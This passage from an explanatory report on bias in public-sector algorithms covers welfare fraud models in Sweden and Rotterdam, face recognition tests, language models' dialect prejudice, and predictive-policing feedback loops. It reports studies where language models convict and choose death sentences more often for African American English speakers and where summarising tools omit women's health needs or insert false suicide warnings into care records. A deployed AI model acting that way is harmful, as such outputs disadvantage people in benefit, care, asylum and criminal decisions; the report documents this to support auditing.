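An agency can fill in some of the missing outcomes by checking people at random. Because suspicion doesn't influence who gets checked, the results also describe the people who weren't checked. The agency can then see how often each group actually makes mistakes and roughly how many cases the model misses.

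The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used a machine learning model to select recipients of temporary parental benefit for investigation. The benefit pays parents who stay at home with a sick child. In 2018 ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency, concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment". The agency rejected this conclusion and later refused to give journalists the data, but the inspectorate gave Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet the outcomes of 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of the people investigated, and the other 1,047 were a random sample.

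The table gives ratios. For instance, the model selected people with a foreign background at nearly 2.5 times the rate of people with a Swedish background.

| Groups compared | Selected by the model | Flagged despite having made no mistake | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign to Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree to degree | 3.31 | over 3 | 1.19 |
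| Below to above median income | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

Women came off worse on every measure. They were more likely to be picked, and when the model picked them it was slightly less likely to be right. For the other three disadvantaged groups the measures conflict, as they did in Amsterdam: the model flagged far more of their innocent members, yet its flags were right more often. If the model flags a share $s$ of a group with precision $q$, and the group's base rate is $b$, then

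$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{s\,(1-q)}{1-b}$$

A modest rise in $q$ does little to offset an $s$ that is two or three times as large. Precision is an average over everyone flagged, so a few obvious cases can make it high even when most of the borderline flags are wrong. An agency that looked only at precision might even conclude that its model was too lenient on people with a foreign background.

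The random sample shows that the model flagged some groups more often than their mistakes alone would explain. All four groups made up a larger share of the people flagged than of the people in the random sample who had made mistakes. They were also over-represented among the people whom the model flagged correctly. The model more often missed mistakes by men, graduates, high earners and people with a Swedish background.

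In the random sample, women made mistakes no more often than men. However, a sample of this size can't detect small differences. About 44% of the people in it were men, and if around a fifth of each sex had made a mistake, chance alone could shift the gap by about five percentage points either way. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007) describes an earlier randomised experiment, from 2006, which found that excess use made up 19% of women's use of the benefit and 28% of men's. The experiment measured money or days rather than people, so it doesn't show that fewer women made mistakes, but it doesn't support checking women more.

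Labels can be wrong even when cases are selected at random. The agency had caseworkers check a random sample of applications, and they found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2%. They did not investigate whether anyone had cheated, but the agency counted every application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud. Nearly a quarter of the faulty applications were therefore labelled as fraud. With a cut-off of four days, the figure would have been just over 6%. Lighthouse Reports could not find out why the agency chose two.

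The data also don't show what caused the disparities. The agency refused to disclose the model, its features or whether it had trained the model on random cases, so it is impossible to tell whether the model reproduced caseworkers' suspicions, a developer treated unchecked people as innocent, or something else went wrong. The records also can't be combined across characteristics, so nobody outside the agency can tell how the model treated, for example, women with a foreign background.

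### How the agency defended the model, and why it stopped

The agency designed its own fairness test after the inspectorate's criticism. The first step compares each group's share of the random sample with its share of the people selected by the model. A group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. Only groups that fail go on to the second step. This compares a group's share of the selected people with its share of the correctly selected people, and allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. If a group fails again, the agency's lawyers decide whether to use the model anyway.

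Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through both steps. Graduates failed the first because their share had halved, but every group passed the second, so the model would have gone ahead unchanged.

The figures for women show how lenient this test is. Women made up about 56% of the random sample. If the model selects them at 1.5 times the men's rate, they make up about 66% of the people selected, which is well within the limit. They would also be about 64% of the people correctly selected, so the second step would find a gap of two points. The model could select women at almost 2.8 times the men's rate before the men's share halved and the model failed the first step. The second step doesn't use the random sample. It checks whether the flags are about equally precise, and doesn't measure the effect on innocent people in the wider population or the cases that the model misses.

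The agency did not dispute the analysis by Lighthouse Reports. It argued that a wrongful selection is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision, and that its models find more errors than random selection does. It told Computer Weekly, for the 2024 article *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, that people entitled to a benefit would receive it whether or not the system had flagged them.

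The claim that the model finds more errors is compatible with everything in the table, since a model can beat random selection and still distribute its mistakes very unevenly. The argument about human investigators holds only if they reliably correct the model and an investigation does no harm to an innocent parent. The agency would not explain why it needed a procedure to ensure equal selection if being selected does no harm.

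Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) opened an inquiry in June 2025. According to IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), the agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY closed the case in November without ruling on whether the model was lawful. The agency told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to assess it against the EU's new AI law, and that it had no plans to bring it back because it now received absence data from employers. These data are direct evidence of whether a parent was at work on a day for which they claimed the benefit, so there is less need to guess from a person's characteristics.

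The agency could run into the problem of missing outcomes again. Since October 2025 it has used a risk profile to select sickness benefit cases for comparison with tax records on earnings. The profile consists of hand-written rules, but evaluators face the same difficulty. Försäkringskassan's *Redovisning av plan för genomförande av uppdrag att förebygga felaktiga utbetalningar* (2026) lists planned measures of accuracy, including the number and share of reviewed cases that turn out to be wrong or right. These measures cover only cases that the profile has already selected, so they can't show how many errors it misses, or whether a random check would have done nearly as well.

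Other Swedish agencies know even less about how their decisions affect different groups. Riksrevisionen examined seven of them, including the police, the tax agency and the Social Insurance Agency, and found that they rarely compare groups. Only the police had compared outcomes statistically to look for ethnic discrimination. Several agencies were unsure whether privacy law allowed them to process the necessary data, but most had not investigated which methods the law would allow.

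### Too few people: Rotterdam's welfare model

Random checks recover missing outcomes, but they don't produce many examples of a small group. Rotterdam's welfare fraud model had both problems. From 2017 to 2021 the city used it to rank about 30,000 recipients, and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code. Because of a mistake by the city, it also obtained the training data, though without the fraud labels.

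The model used 315 variables, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people using up to nine questions. Each new tree was trained to correct the errors of the previous ones. In the training data, which came from past investigations, people were labelled "fraud" even when they had broken a rule unintentionally.

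People under 27 made up about 7% of the city's welfare recipients, so representative training data would have contained about 880 of them. The actual data contained 52. Yet age was the most important variable in the model, with nearly three times the influence of the next one, and younger people got higher scores. Changing only age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559.

Fifty-two people are too few to support such a conclusion. If half of them had the fraud label, the margin of error on that half would be about 14 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for a group of 880. The decision trees worsen the problem by repeatedly splitting people into smaller groups. After two or three questions, a branch may contain only a handful of the 52, and the model then either generalizes from their peculiarities or gives young people the same score as somewhat older ones.

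The same shortage affects other features. One variable recorded a person's language using codes for 265 languages, but the training data contained only about 12,700 people. That is an average of fewer than 50 people per language, and many languages must have had far fewer. A large number of people had the code "0", which the city could not explain, and they were over-represented among the high scores.

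Combinations of features are rarer still. To test how the model treated them, Lighthouse Reports made copies of the training data and changed selected facts about everyone in them. The model flagged more than five times as many people in the copy where everyone was a migrant mother as in the copy where everyone was a single Dutch man. This shows how the model would respond to such people, whether or not they really commit more fraud. But some of the invented profiles were implausible, such as people over 60 with young children, and the model's scores for them have little basis in the training data.

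More data would have helped Rotterdam only if the city had collected it differently. About half of the people in the training data had the fraud label, compared with around 21% of the recipients whom the city had checked at random. The city also took cases from anonymous tips and from themed investigations, which might target all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Selecting cases this way could distort the ranking, whereas including too many fraud cases regardless of who the people were would have made all the scores too high but left the ranking roughly the same.

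Suppose that men and women break the rules equally often, but that women mostly enter the data through tips, which are right 60% of the time, and men through themed investigations, which are right 30% of the time. The model will then rate women as twice as risky as men. Adding thousands more women from the same source would only make the model more confident in that rating. Lighthouse Reports describes this mechanism as likely, but could not establish which groups it affected in Rotterdam.

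A simple random sample would have removed that distortion but left most of the shortage of young people. Of 1,000 recipients checked at random, only about 69 would have been under 27. An agency that wants reliable scores for a small group has to draw extra people at random from that group, then give each of them less weight when calculating figures for the whole population.

Rotterdam's tests found that the model was only 50% better than random selection. If that refers to the share of flagged people who had broken a rule, the model's share was about 32%, so around two thirds of the people it flagged had done nothing wrong. The city paused the model in 2021 after finding bias it couldn't eliminate.

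### One formula for unlike groups

A model can also fail a group for which it has plenty of data, through what Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias. Suppose that in most groups of claimants, 30% of claims from people who move house often are wrong, compared with 10% from people who stay put. Among seasonal farm workers the pattern is reversed. Those who move often are following the harvest, and 10% of their claims are wrong. Those who stay put may have found a permanent job that they haven't reported, and 30% of their claims are wrong.

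If farm workers are a tenth of claimants, half of farm workers and half of other claimants move often, and the model has no data on who is a farm worker, it will score frequent movers at 28% and everyone else at 12%. These scores are close to correct for most claimants, but almost exactly reversed for farm workers.

Adding more farm workers to the data makes the model worse for everyone else without making it useful for farm workers. Once they make up half of the examples, the two patterns cancel and every claimant gets a score of 20%. The model needs a way to tell the groups apart, either an occupation variable or a separate formula for farm workers. As with bias reversal, hiding group membership from the model can hurt the people this is supposed to protect. But a separate formula has to learn from the smaller group's data alone, which raises the same problem as with the 52 young people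 in Rotterdam.

### Training that favours the majority

Even when a better compromise exists, ordinary training may not produce it. Training minimises the average error, so a group that supplies 5% of the examples has only 5% of the weight in that average.

Suppose a developer has two candidate models. The first is wrong about 10% of the majority and 40% of a minority that makes up a twentieth of the cases. The second is wrong about 13% of each group. The overall error rate is 11.5% for the first model and 13% for the second, so training picks the first. It will also look better in a report that gives only overall accuracy.

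The developer can change the result by giving the two groups equal weight in training. The first model's average error then becomes 25%, so training produces the second model instead. Among 10,000 people, the second model makes 135 fewer mistakes about the minority but 285 more about the majority.

### Face recognition

Testers can measure such differences unusually clearly in face recognition, because they know who is in each photograph and don't have to rely on an official's opinion. A false positive here means the software matches a face to the wrong person.

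Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms for NIST in 2019. When the software judged whether two photographs showed the same person, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such large gap between Asian and white faces. This suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters, although the researchers didn't examine those data directly, and developers in different countries may differ in other ways.

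Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search for a face in the Police National Database, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. At one of the lower threshold settings, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The last figure combines rates of 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. Reporting results only by ethnicity would have greatly overstated the risk for Black men and understated it by nearly half for Black women.

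## What language models take from human writing and ratings

Public offices now use language models to summarise files, transcribe interviews and draft letters. These models learn mainly from prose that people wrote for other purposes, and then from people's ratings of the models' answers. Prose has no separate field for the outcome of a case, so its errors are harder to locate than wrong or missing labels.

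### How prose differs from case records

A benefits database records every claim, including thousands of routine ones, but people write about what seems worth mentioning. Newspapers report fraud convictions and ignore the correct claims that the office paid the same day. Suppose that 3% of claims are wrong, but half of published stories about claimants concern fraud. A model that learns from these stories will link claimants with fraud far more strongly than the facts justify, even if every story is true.

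Prose also shows which words tend to appear together. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, give the example of "cause", a neutral word that acquires a negative association because it often appears near words for bad things, such as "damage" and "illness". Words for social groups acquire associations in the same way.

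Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed in 2017 that software picks up human biases from ordinary text. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words. If someone sorts "tulip" faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, the test records an association. Caliskan and colleagues measured the closeness of word embeddings instead of reaction times. According to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), embeddings trained on large public collections such as Wikipedia and Google News consistently reproduced the human biases. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) quotes Caliskan and colleagues' conclusion that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases".

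Some writers also supply far more of the text than others. African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, accounts for between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training sets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). This is partly because developers' filters remove a disproportionate amount of text in this dialect.

### Pretraining: what usually comes next

In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through a text and gives a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Training minimises the average penalty

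$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the word that actually came next. The penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the shares in the text. If writers follow "the nurse said that" with "she" nine times out of ten, the model learns 90%, whatever the true share of women among nurses. The formula makes no distinction between a fact about nurses and a habit of writers.

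Rare ways of writing are at a disadvantage because they have little weight in the average and because what a model learns from standard English may not carry over to them. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared how different texts would change a model during training. The same problem written in standard English and in African American English pushed the model in directions that differed more than those from two unrelated texts in standard English.

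The gap in accuracy between the dialects might come from the software that splits text into tokens, which might keep "building" whole but cut "buildin'" into three pieces. Yang tested this by giving nine models the text one character at a time instead. The gap widened in five of them and narrowed in four, so the splitting can't be the main cause.

### Preference training: how a majority becomes a rule

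A pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions helpfully. Developers therefore show raters pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and fit a second model, the *reward model*, to these choices. As with other annotators, the raters' judgements become labels. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a score $r$ and sets

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

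Suppose 70% of raters prefer a brief, formal style of refusal letter to a longer one that explains each reason. The reward model fits this split if it scores the formal letter $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, higher than the other. At this stage, the scores accurately reflect the raters' disagreement.

The disagreement disappears in the next step, when developers train the language model to earn high scores. If they asked only for the highest score, it would write the formal letter every time, because 0.85 more is always better. In practice they usually add a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the pretrained model. The best the model can then do is to multiply its original odds of writing the formal letter by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. If it originally wrote each letter half of the time, it ends up writing the formal one this often:

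| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Raters split 70 to 30 | Raters split 55 to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 88% |

With a weak penalty, even a slight preference among raters becomes close to a uniform rule, much as a threshold enlarges a small difference in scores. This is harmless when the majority is right about a fact, but the 30% in the minority may have been people who need the reasons for a decision in order to appeal it.

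Some evidence suggests that reward models disadvantage certain dialects. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research in which reward models often scored texts in African American English lower and were on average 4% less accurate on them. Yang found a less consistent pattern. Reward models scored words found only in the African American English versions higher than words found only in the standard ones, but whether they penalised the dialect when scoring whole pieces of reasoning depended on the model and the task.

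### Judging people by their dialect

Preference training can remove the prejudices that raters notice and leave the rest. The main evidence is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which tested 12 versions of five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English, and a second set of unpaired tweets. They put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability each model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. The sentences did not mention race. For comparison, the researchers also asked the models directly about African Americans.

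The two methods gave nearly opposite results. In the preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, GPT-4's top five adjectives for African Americans as a named group were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in the dialect, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Overall, the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in people, including those in the first such study, from 1933. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain these associations.

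The researchers also asked the models to decide criminal cases, given only a tweet by the defendant. When the charge was unspecified, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. These results show that the associations can affect the models' decisions as well as their descriptions of people, but they don't predict the effect in a real office, where the file would contain more evidence than one tweet.

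Larger models showed less prejudice against African Americans when the researchers named the group, but more when only the dialect revealed it. To examine the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives the models associated with African Americans as a named group rose from −0.2 to 1.0. For the dialect, it was −1.1 in GPT-3 and −1.0 in GPT-3.5, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models differ in other ways too, so human feedback may not account for all of the improvement.

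Hofmann and colleagues propose that developers know about open racism and filter it out of the training text or train against it. Common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. An agency that tests a model by asking its opinion of ethnic groups would therefore miss this dialect bias.

### What has changed in newer models

Models newer than those in that study still show prejudice against the dialect. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave the same paired tweets to DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 and a small GPT-4 model, and asked for scores from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models scored each tweet separately, the scores for nearly every trait favoured standard English, though the differences were mostly small to moderate. When the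 models saw both versions together, the differences grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3.

This could matter for an office that uses a model to sort letters by urgency, if the model sees several letters at once. How a model scores tweets for politeness is a poor guide to how it scores letters for urgency, but scoring each letter separately is a simple precaution.

There is less support for the idea that models behave well once a group is named. In the side-by-side test, telling DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model which dialect each tweet was in made the bias worse. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that naming the dialect increased the bias more than using it did. These results are compatible with those of Hofmann and colleagues, who named African Americans rather than their dialect. Developers may have trained models to speak well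 of ethnic groups without doing the same for dialects.

Newer models still reason less accurately about questions in African American English. Yang found this gap in every model family tested, including GPT-5.5, on mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning. A claimant who uses that dialect to explain a change in household income may get a worse answer, even from a model with no prejudice against them.

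Word associations have changed more. Apsel and Jones gave models a list of words, such as ones about career and family, and asked them to attach a man's or a woman's name to each. They tested 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. A score of 1 means that every word went with the stereotype, and 0 means no overall leaning. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.589 when it answered directly, which means about 79% of the words went with the stereotype. When it reasoned first, it scored 0.181. GPT-4.1 scored 0.413, while o3, a separate OpenAI model that always reasons, scored 0.130. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, which stayed between 0.46 and 0.52.

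The improvement was largest for the association between race and guilt, and close to zero for skin tone and weight. Reasoning also did not reduce non-social associations like the one with "cause". This fits the idea that developers have trained models to recognise well-known stereotypes, and that reasoning lets them apply that training. Apsel and Jones suggest more simply that the result for skin tone and weight was weak because words such as "dark" and "thin" have other meanings.

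### Is a model safer if it only summarises?

Agencies often reply that their models don't decide anything. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes its summarising tool as an aid that cannot replace any part of the decision.

*Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025), a study with the Dutch benefits agency UWV, provides the best support for this view. Huijzer and Chen took 70 short requests, including ones for welfare and a work visa, and varied the person's age, sex and background. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had to answer yes or no, they tended to favour women, younger people and African Americans. The largest gap in GPT-4o's answers was between African Americans and European Americans when the prompts were in Dutch. It was 19 percentage points on the ten requests where the model was not already nearly certain, and under four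 points over all 70.

The researchers then had the models summarise the requests, removed the words that revealed who the person was, and asked for a decision based on the summary. The only statistically significant difference was that GPT-3.5 favoured 25-year-olds in English, and with so many comparisons this may have been due to chance. So the models favoured some groups when they decided directly from the requests, but their summaries passed on almost none of that bias.

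Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, reached a different result with real records. He used social workers' descriptions of older people's needs from a London council, written between 2010 and 2020. He excluded those that would not make sense with the sex changed, such as records of a mastectomy, and produced a male and a female version of each of the remaining 617. Four models each summarised every version at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries.

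| Model | Difference between summaries of men and women |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | None on any measure |
| Gemma (Google, 2024) | Largest; women's health problems appeared less often and in vaguer words |
| BART (Meta, 2019) | Some; different facts included, more subjective language about men |
| T5 (Google, 2019) | Some; different facts included |

Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8% more about mental health. Of its 19 uses of "disabled", 18 described men. In one pair of descriptions, Gemma wrote that the man "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", but described the woman as independent despite her limitations. In another, it named the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19, but called the same conditions "health complications" for the woman.

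Gemma's summaries of women scored as more positive than its summaries of men on two sentiment measures. Councils allocate care according to need, so the more positive summaries are the harmful ones, like the health care scores that were too low for Black patients. Rickman didn't test whether social workers would have given the women less care, but the summaries differed in the facts on which social workers would base that decision.

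### Why the two studies disagree

The Dutch study used different models, which may be better at this task. It was also a less sensitive test. Its requests averaged 120 words, which leaves little to omit, whereas the London descriptions ran from 200 to 500. It also measured whether a summary changed the model's yes-or-no answer. If that answer was almost certain from the start, a summary could omit a relevant fact without changing the answer.

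Averages can also hide differences. If naming a woman raises the chance of approval by ten points in half of cases and lowers it by ten in the others, the average effect is zero, although her sex affects every decision. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) looked at individual answers to medical questions. Adding a phrase about the patient's demographic group changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers, or 20.3%. Even the most accurate model, MedGemma 27B, changed 16% of its answers. Results from this test are harder to interpret in medicine, because a patient's age or sex can be a good reason to change a diagnosis.

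Some changes may also be random. Rickman notes that the same model can summarise the same text differently each time. A fair test would therefore check whether changing the person's sex produces more differences than summarising the identical record twice.

A model that shows little bias on one task may show more on another. Llama 3 did well on care records, but Rickman cites other work that found more gender bias in it than in other models when it summarised Wikipedia content. Published studies may also overstate how common bias is, because findings of no bias are less likely to attract attention. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that about 15 of 16 studies found gender bias, but most of them tested older models.

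### How an omission changes a decision

Rickman checked whether the models had invented diagnoses and found 18 cases in nearly 1.6 million opportunities. Almost all of the difference between the summaries of men and women came from omissions.

Suppose a woman qualifies for daily care because she has fallen twice, can't wash without help and has nobody at home at night. The summary mentions the falls and the washing but leaves out that she is alone at night, saying only that she "lives in a town house". The official applies the rules correctly to these facts and offers two visits a week. Every sentence in the summary is true and the decision letter agrees with it, so a reviewer who compares the two finds nothing wrong, and the council records the case as correctly decided.

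Small differences in how often summaries omit facts can add up when a claim needs several facts. If a summary has a 97% chance of including each of three necessary facts when it is about a man and a 92% chance when it is about a woman, and the chances are independent, all three facts are included for 91% of men but only 78% of women.

An invented fact in a summary is easier to catch than an omission, because a reader can check each sentence of the summary against the original. Finding an omission requires reading the whole original, which takes the time the summary was supposed to save. A model that only drafts is therefore not necessarily safer than one that decides. An auditor can compare outcomes between groups whether a biased model makes the decisions or an official bases them on its summaries, but in the second case the records link the outcomes to the official and the case facts instead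 of the model.

Drafting tools can also repeat slanted wording. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that a police tool could choose the wrong pronoun for a witness because of the person's profession, or copy victim-blaming language from officers' statements. The paper predicts these errors but does not measure them. Official documents do contain slanted wording that a tool could copy, since *The "10th Juror"* (2026) works with 3,747 sentences from Dutch government documents that annotators checked for nine kinds of bureaucratic bias.

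### Asylum interviews and social work records

The Home Office tested its summarising tool on asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. Caseworkers who had the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. In a sample of decisions, the share that passed a quality review was similar with and without the tool.

This result is reassuring only under the pilot's conditions. Technical specialists read every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so caseworkers never used those. The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, which made them harder to check.

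The pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but the Home Office acknowledged that it was too small to test every characteristic. In 30 cases from one country, an error rate of 9% would mean about three bad summaries and twice that rate would mean five or six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that nobody outside the department knows how the 9% of summaries with errors were distributed by nationality, language or complexity.

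The tool went into regular use on 27 April 2026. When asked how the department would keep faulty summaries from caseworkers, the minister replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). He did not mention anyone checking the summaries first. His safeguard would catch omissions if caseworkers read each transcript as carefully as they did before, but then it is hard to see how the tool saves time. Applicants can't easily catch omissions themselves, because the department doesn't show them the summary, according to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service.

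Social workers face a related problem with tools that record and write up their meetings. The charity CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes research by the Ada Lovelace Institute that found such tools in use at 85 local authorities, and reports that some had put false warnings of suicidal thoughts into official records. A social worker who was at the meeting could notice the error, but a colleague who opens the file a year later would have no reason to doubt it.

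The institute interviewed 39 social workers across 17 authorities, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. Almost all of them saw benefits in AI transcription tools. Interviews can't show how often the tools make mistakes, or whether they make more with some accents. The councils' own evaluations don't show this either, because they focus on efficiency rather than the effect on people receiving care.

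## When decisions shape later data and officials follow the score

When officials use a model, its scores influence which cases they examine, and what they find goes into the next round of training data. Researchers call this cycle a *feedback loop*. The best-studied loops involve police patrols, because dozens of American police forces have used software to predict where crime will occur.

### Two districts with equal crime

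Suppose two districts, Northside and Southside, have the same amount of crime, but police records happen to show 11 incidents in Northside and 10 in Southside. Each day the police send their only patrol to the district with the higher count, and the patrol records one incident there.

On the first day the patrol goes to Northside, and the district's count of recorded crimes rises to 12. Northside now looks slightly worse, so the patrol returns the next day. After 100 days Northside has 111 recorded crimes and Southside has 10, and Northside's share of the total has risen from 52% to 92%. Just as much crime happened in Southside, but no officer was there to record it.

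Every record is true, but because the patrol never visits Southside, no new record can show that the ranking is wrong.

### What happens under a gentler rule

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that divides its patrols in proportion to recorded crime. The model is an urn with one ball for each recorded incident, such as 11 red balls for Northside and 10 black ones for Southside. Each day the force draws a ball, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the force adds another ball of that colour.

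When crime rates are equal, the share of red balls in this urn settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. Starting from 11 and 10, the share ends up between about 32% and 73% in 95% of runs, and its average across runs stays at 52%. Larger starting counts keep the split closer to its original value. If prejudiced policing had left counts of 600 and 300, the loop would preserve the old bias without enlarging it, and patrols would stay near two to one indefinitely even though the districts have the same amount of crime.

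The outcome is more extreme when the rates differ. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols, although its fair share would be about 52%.

However, "eventually" can be a very long time. Ignoring chance, if one district's count has grown by a factor of $k$, the other's has grown by a factor of $k^{1.1}$. If the two start with equal counts, the second district reaches nine tenths of the records only when the first district's count has multiplied by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, which would never happen in a force that keeps all its records.

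The loop moves much faster when crime rates differ more or when the software discards old records, since each new record then makes up a larger share of the total. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in the two parts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug crime. They used an urn model in which balls represented crime records, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to one of the areas, but over 1,000 simulated days the model converged on sending every patrol to that area.

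### The Oakland simulation

The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which tested an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading vendor of such software. PredPol adapted its method from models of earthquake aftershocks. The predicted crime rate in place $r$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i<t} \theta\omega\, e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

where $\mu_r$ is the place's background rate, and each past incident, at time $t_i$, adds some risk that fades as the days pass. Only recorded incidents enter the formula.

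To estimate drug crime without police data, Lum and Isaac built an artificial population that matched Oakland's demographics and combined it with a national survey of drug use. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police records for 2010 showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere. When the researchers ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, it targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people.

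That disparity involved no feedback, because the simulated patrols had not yet changed any records. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, then used the enlarged records for later predictions. The algorithm gave increasingly high probabilities of crime in the places it was already targeting. The 20% increase was an assumption, so the simulation does not test whether extra patrols actually find more crime.

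Readers asked whether the findings still apply, since PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the study used a version of the Oakland police's crime reports, which the article had described in simplified language. This answers only part of the objection. Drug offences seldom have a victim who calls the police, so most reports of them still depend on police activity, whereas burglary reports usually come from the victim.

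Feedback loops can also arise without sophisticated software. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared predictive methods in Baltimore with ordinary "hot spots" policing, which sends officers to areas with many past crimes. Both produced feedback loops. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was more accurate and less biased on average, but its bias grew faster. In some runs the excess patrols went to White neighbourhoods, so knowing that a loop exists isn't enough to predict whom it will harm.

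### When loops don't run away

Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop because they come from both districts wherever the patrol goes. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the second district's share of patrols in the example with rates of 10% and 11% settles at 53.6% instead of 100%, according to Ensign and colleagues' formula. That is close to the correct share of 52.4%, but the distortion disappears completely only if reports are the sole source of data.

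This calculation assumes that people in both districts report crime equally reliably. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and others in which reporting rates differed between districts. Districts where fewer victims went to the police got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their actual crime rate. Relying on victims' reports removes the feedback but brings back label bias.

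Random patrols also help if the developer treats their results separately. Suppose Northside gets 90 of the 100 patrols because of its higher count, and the other ten are assigned at random, five to each district. Counting every incident gives totals of 106 and 15, almost as lopsided as before. If the only new incidents counted are those from random patrols, the totals are 16 and 15. The random sample of parental benefit cases in Sweden was valuable for the same reason.

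Another remedy is to correct for search effort. If police go to one district 90% of the time and the other 10%, Ensign and colleagues propose that they discard 90% of the incidents they discover in the first and 10% of those they discover in the second. If police discovered 900 incidents in the first district and 100 in the second, 90 would remain for each. They can do this without altering the software. In tests with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected predictions stayed around the true ratio but remained noisy. The method doesn't work in the opening example, because a patrol that never visits Southside makes no discoveries there to adjust.

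A benefits office can avoid some of this by having its model predict the share of checks that find an error, because doing more checks doesn't by itself raise that share. But if the model wrongly rates a group as low-risk and the office stops checking that group, nothing will correct the rating.

### Evidence from real patrols

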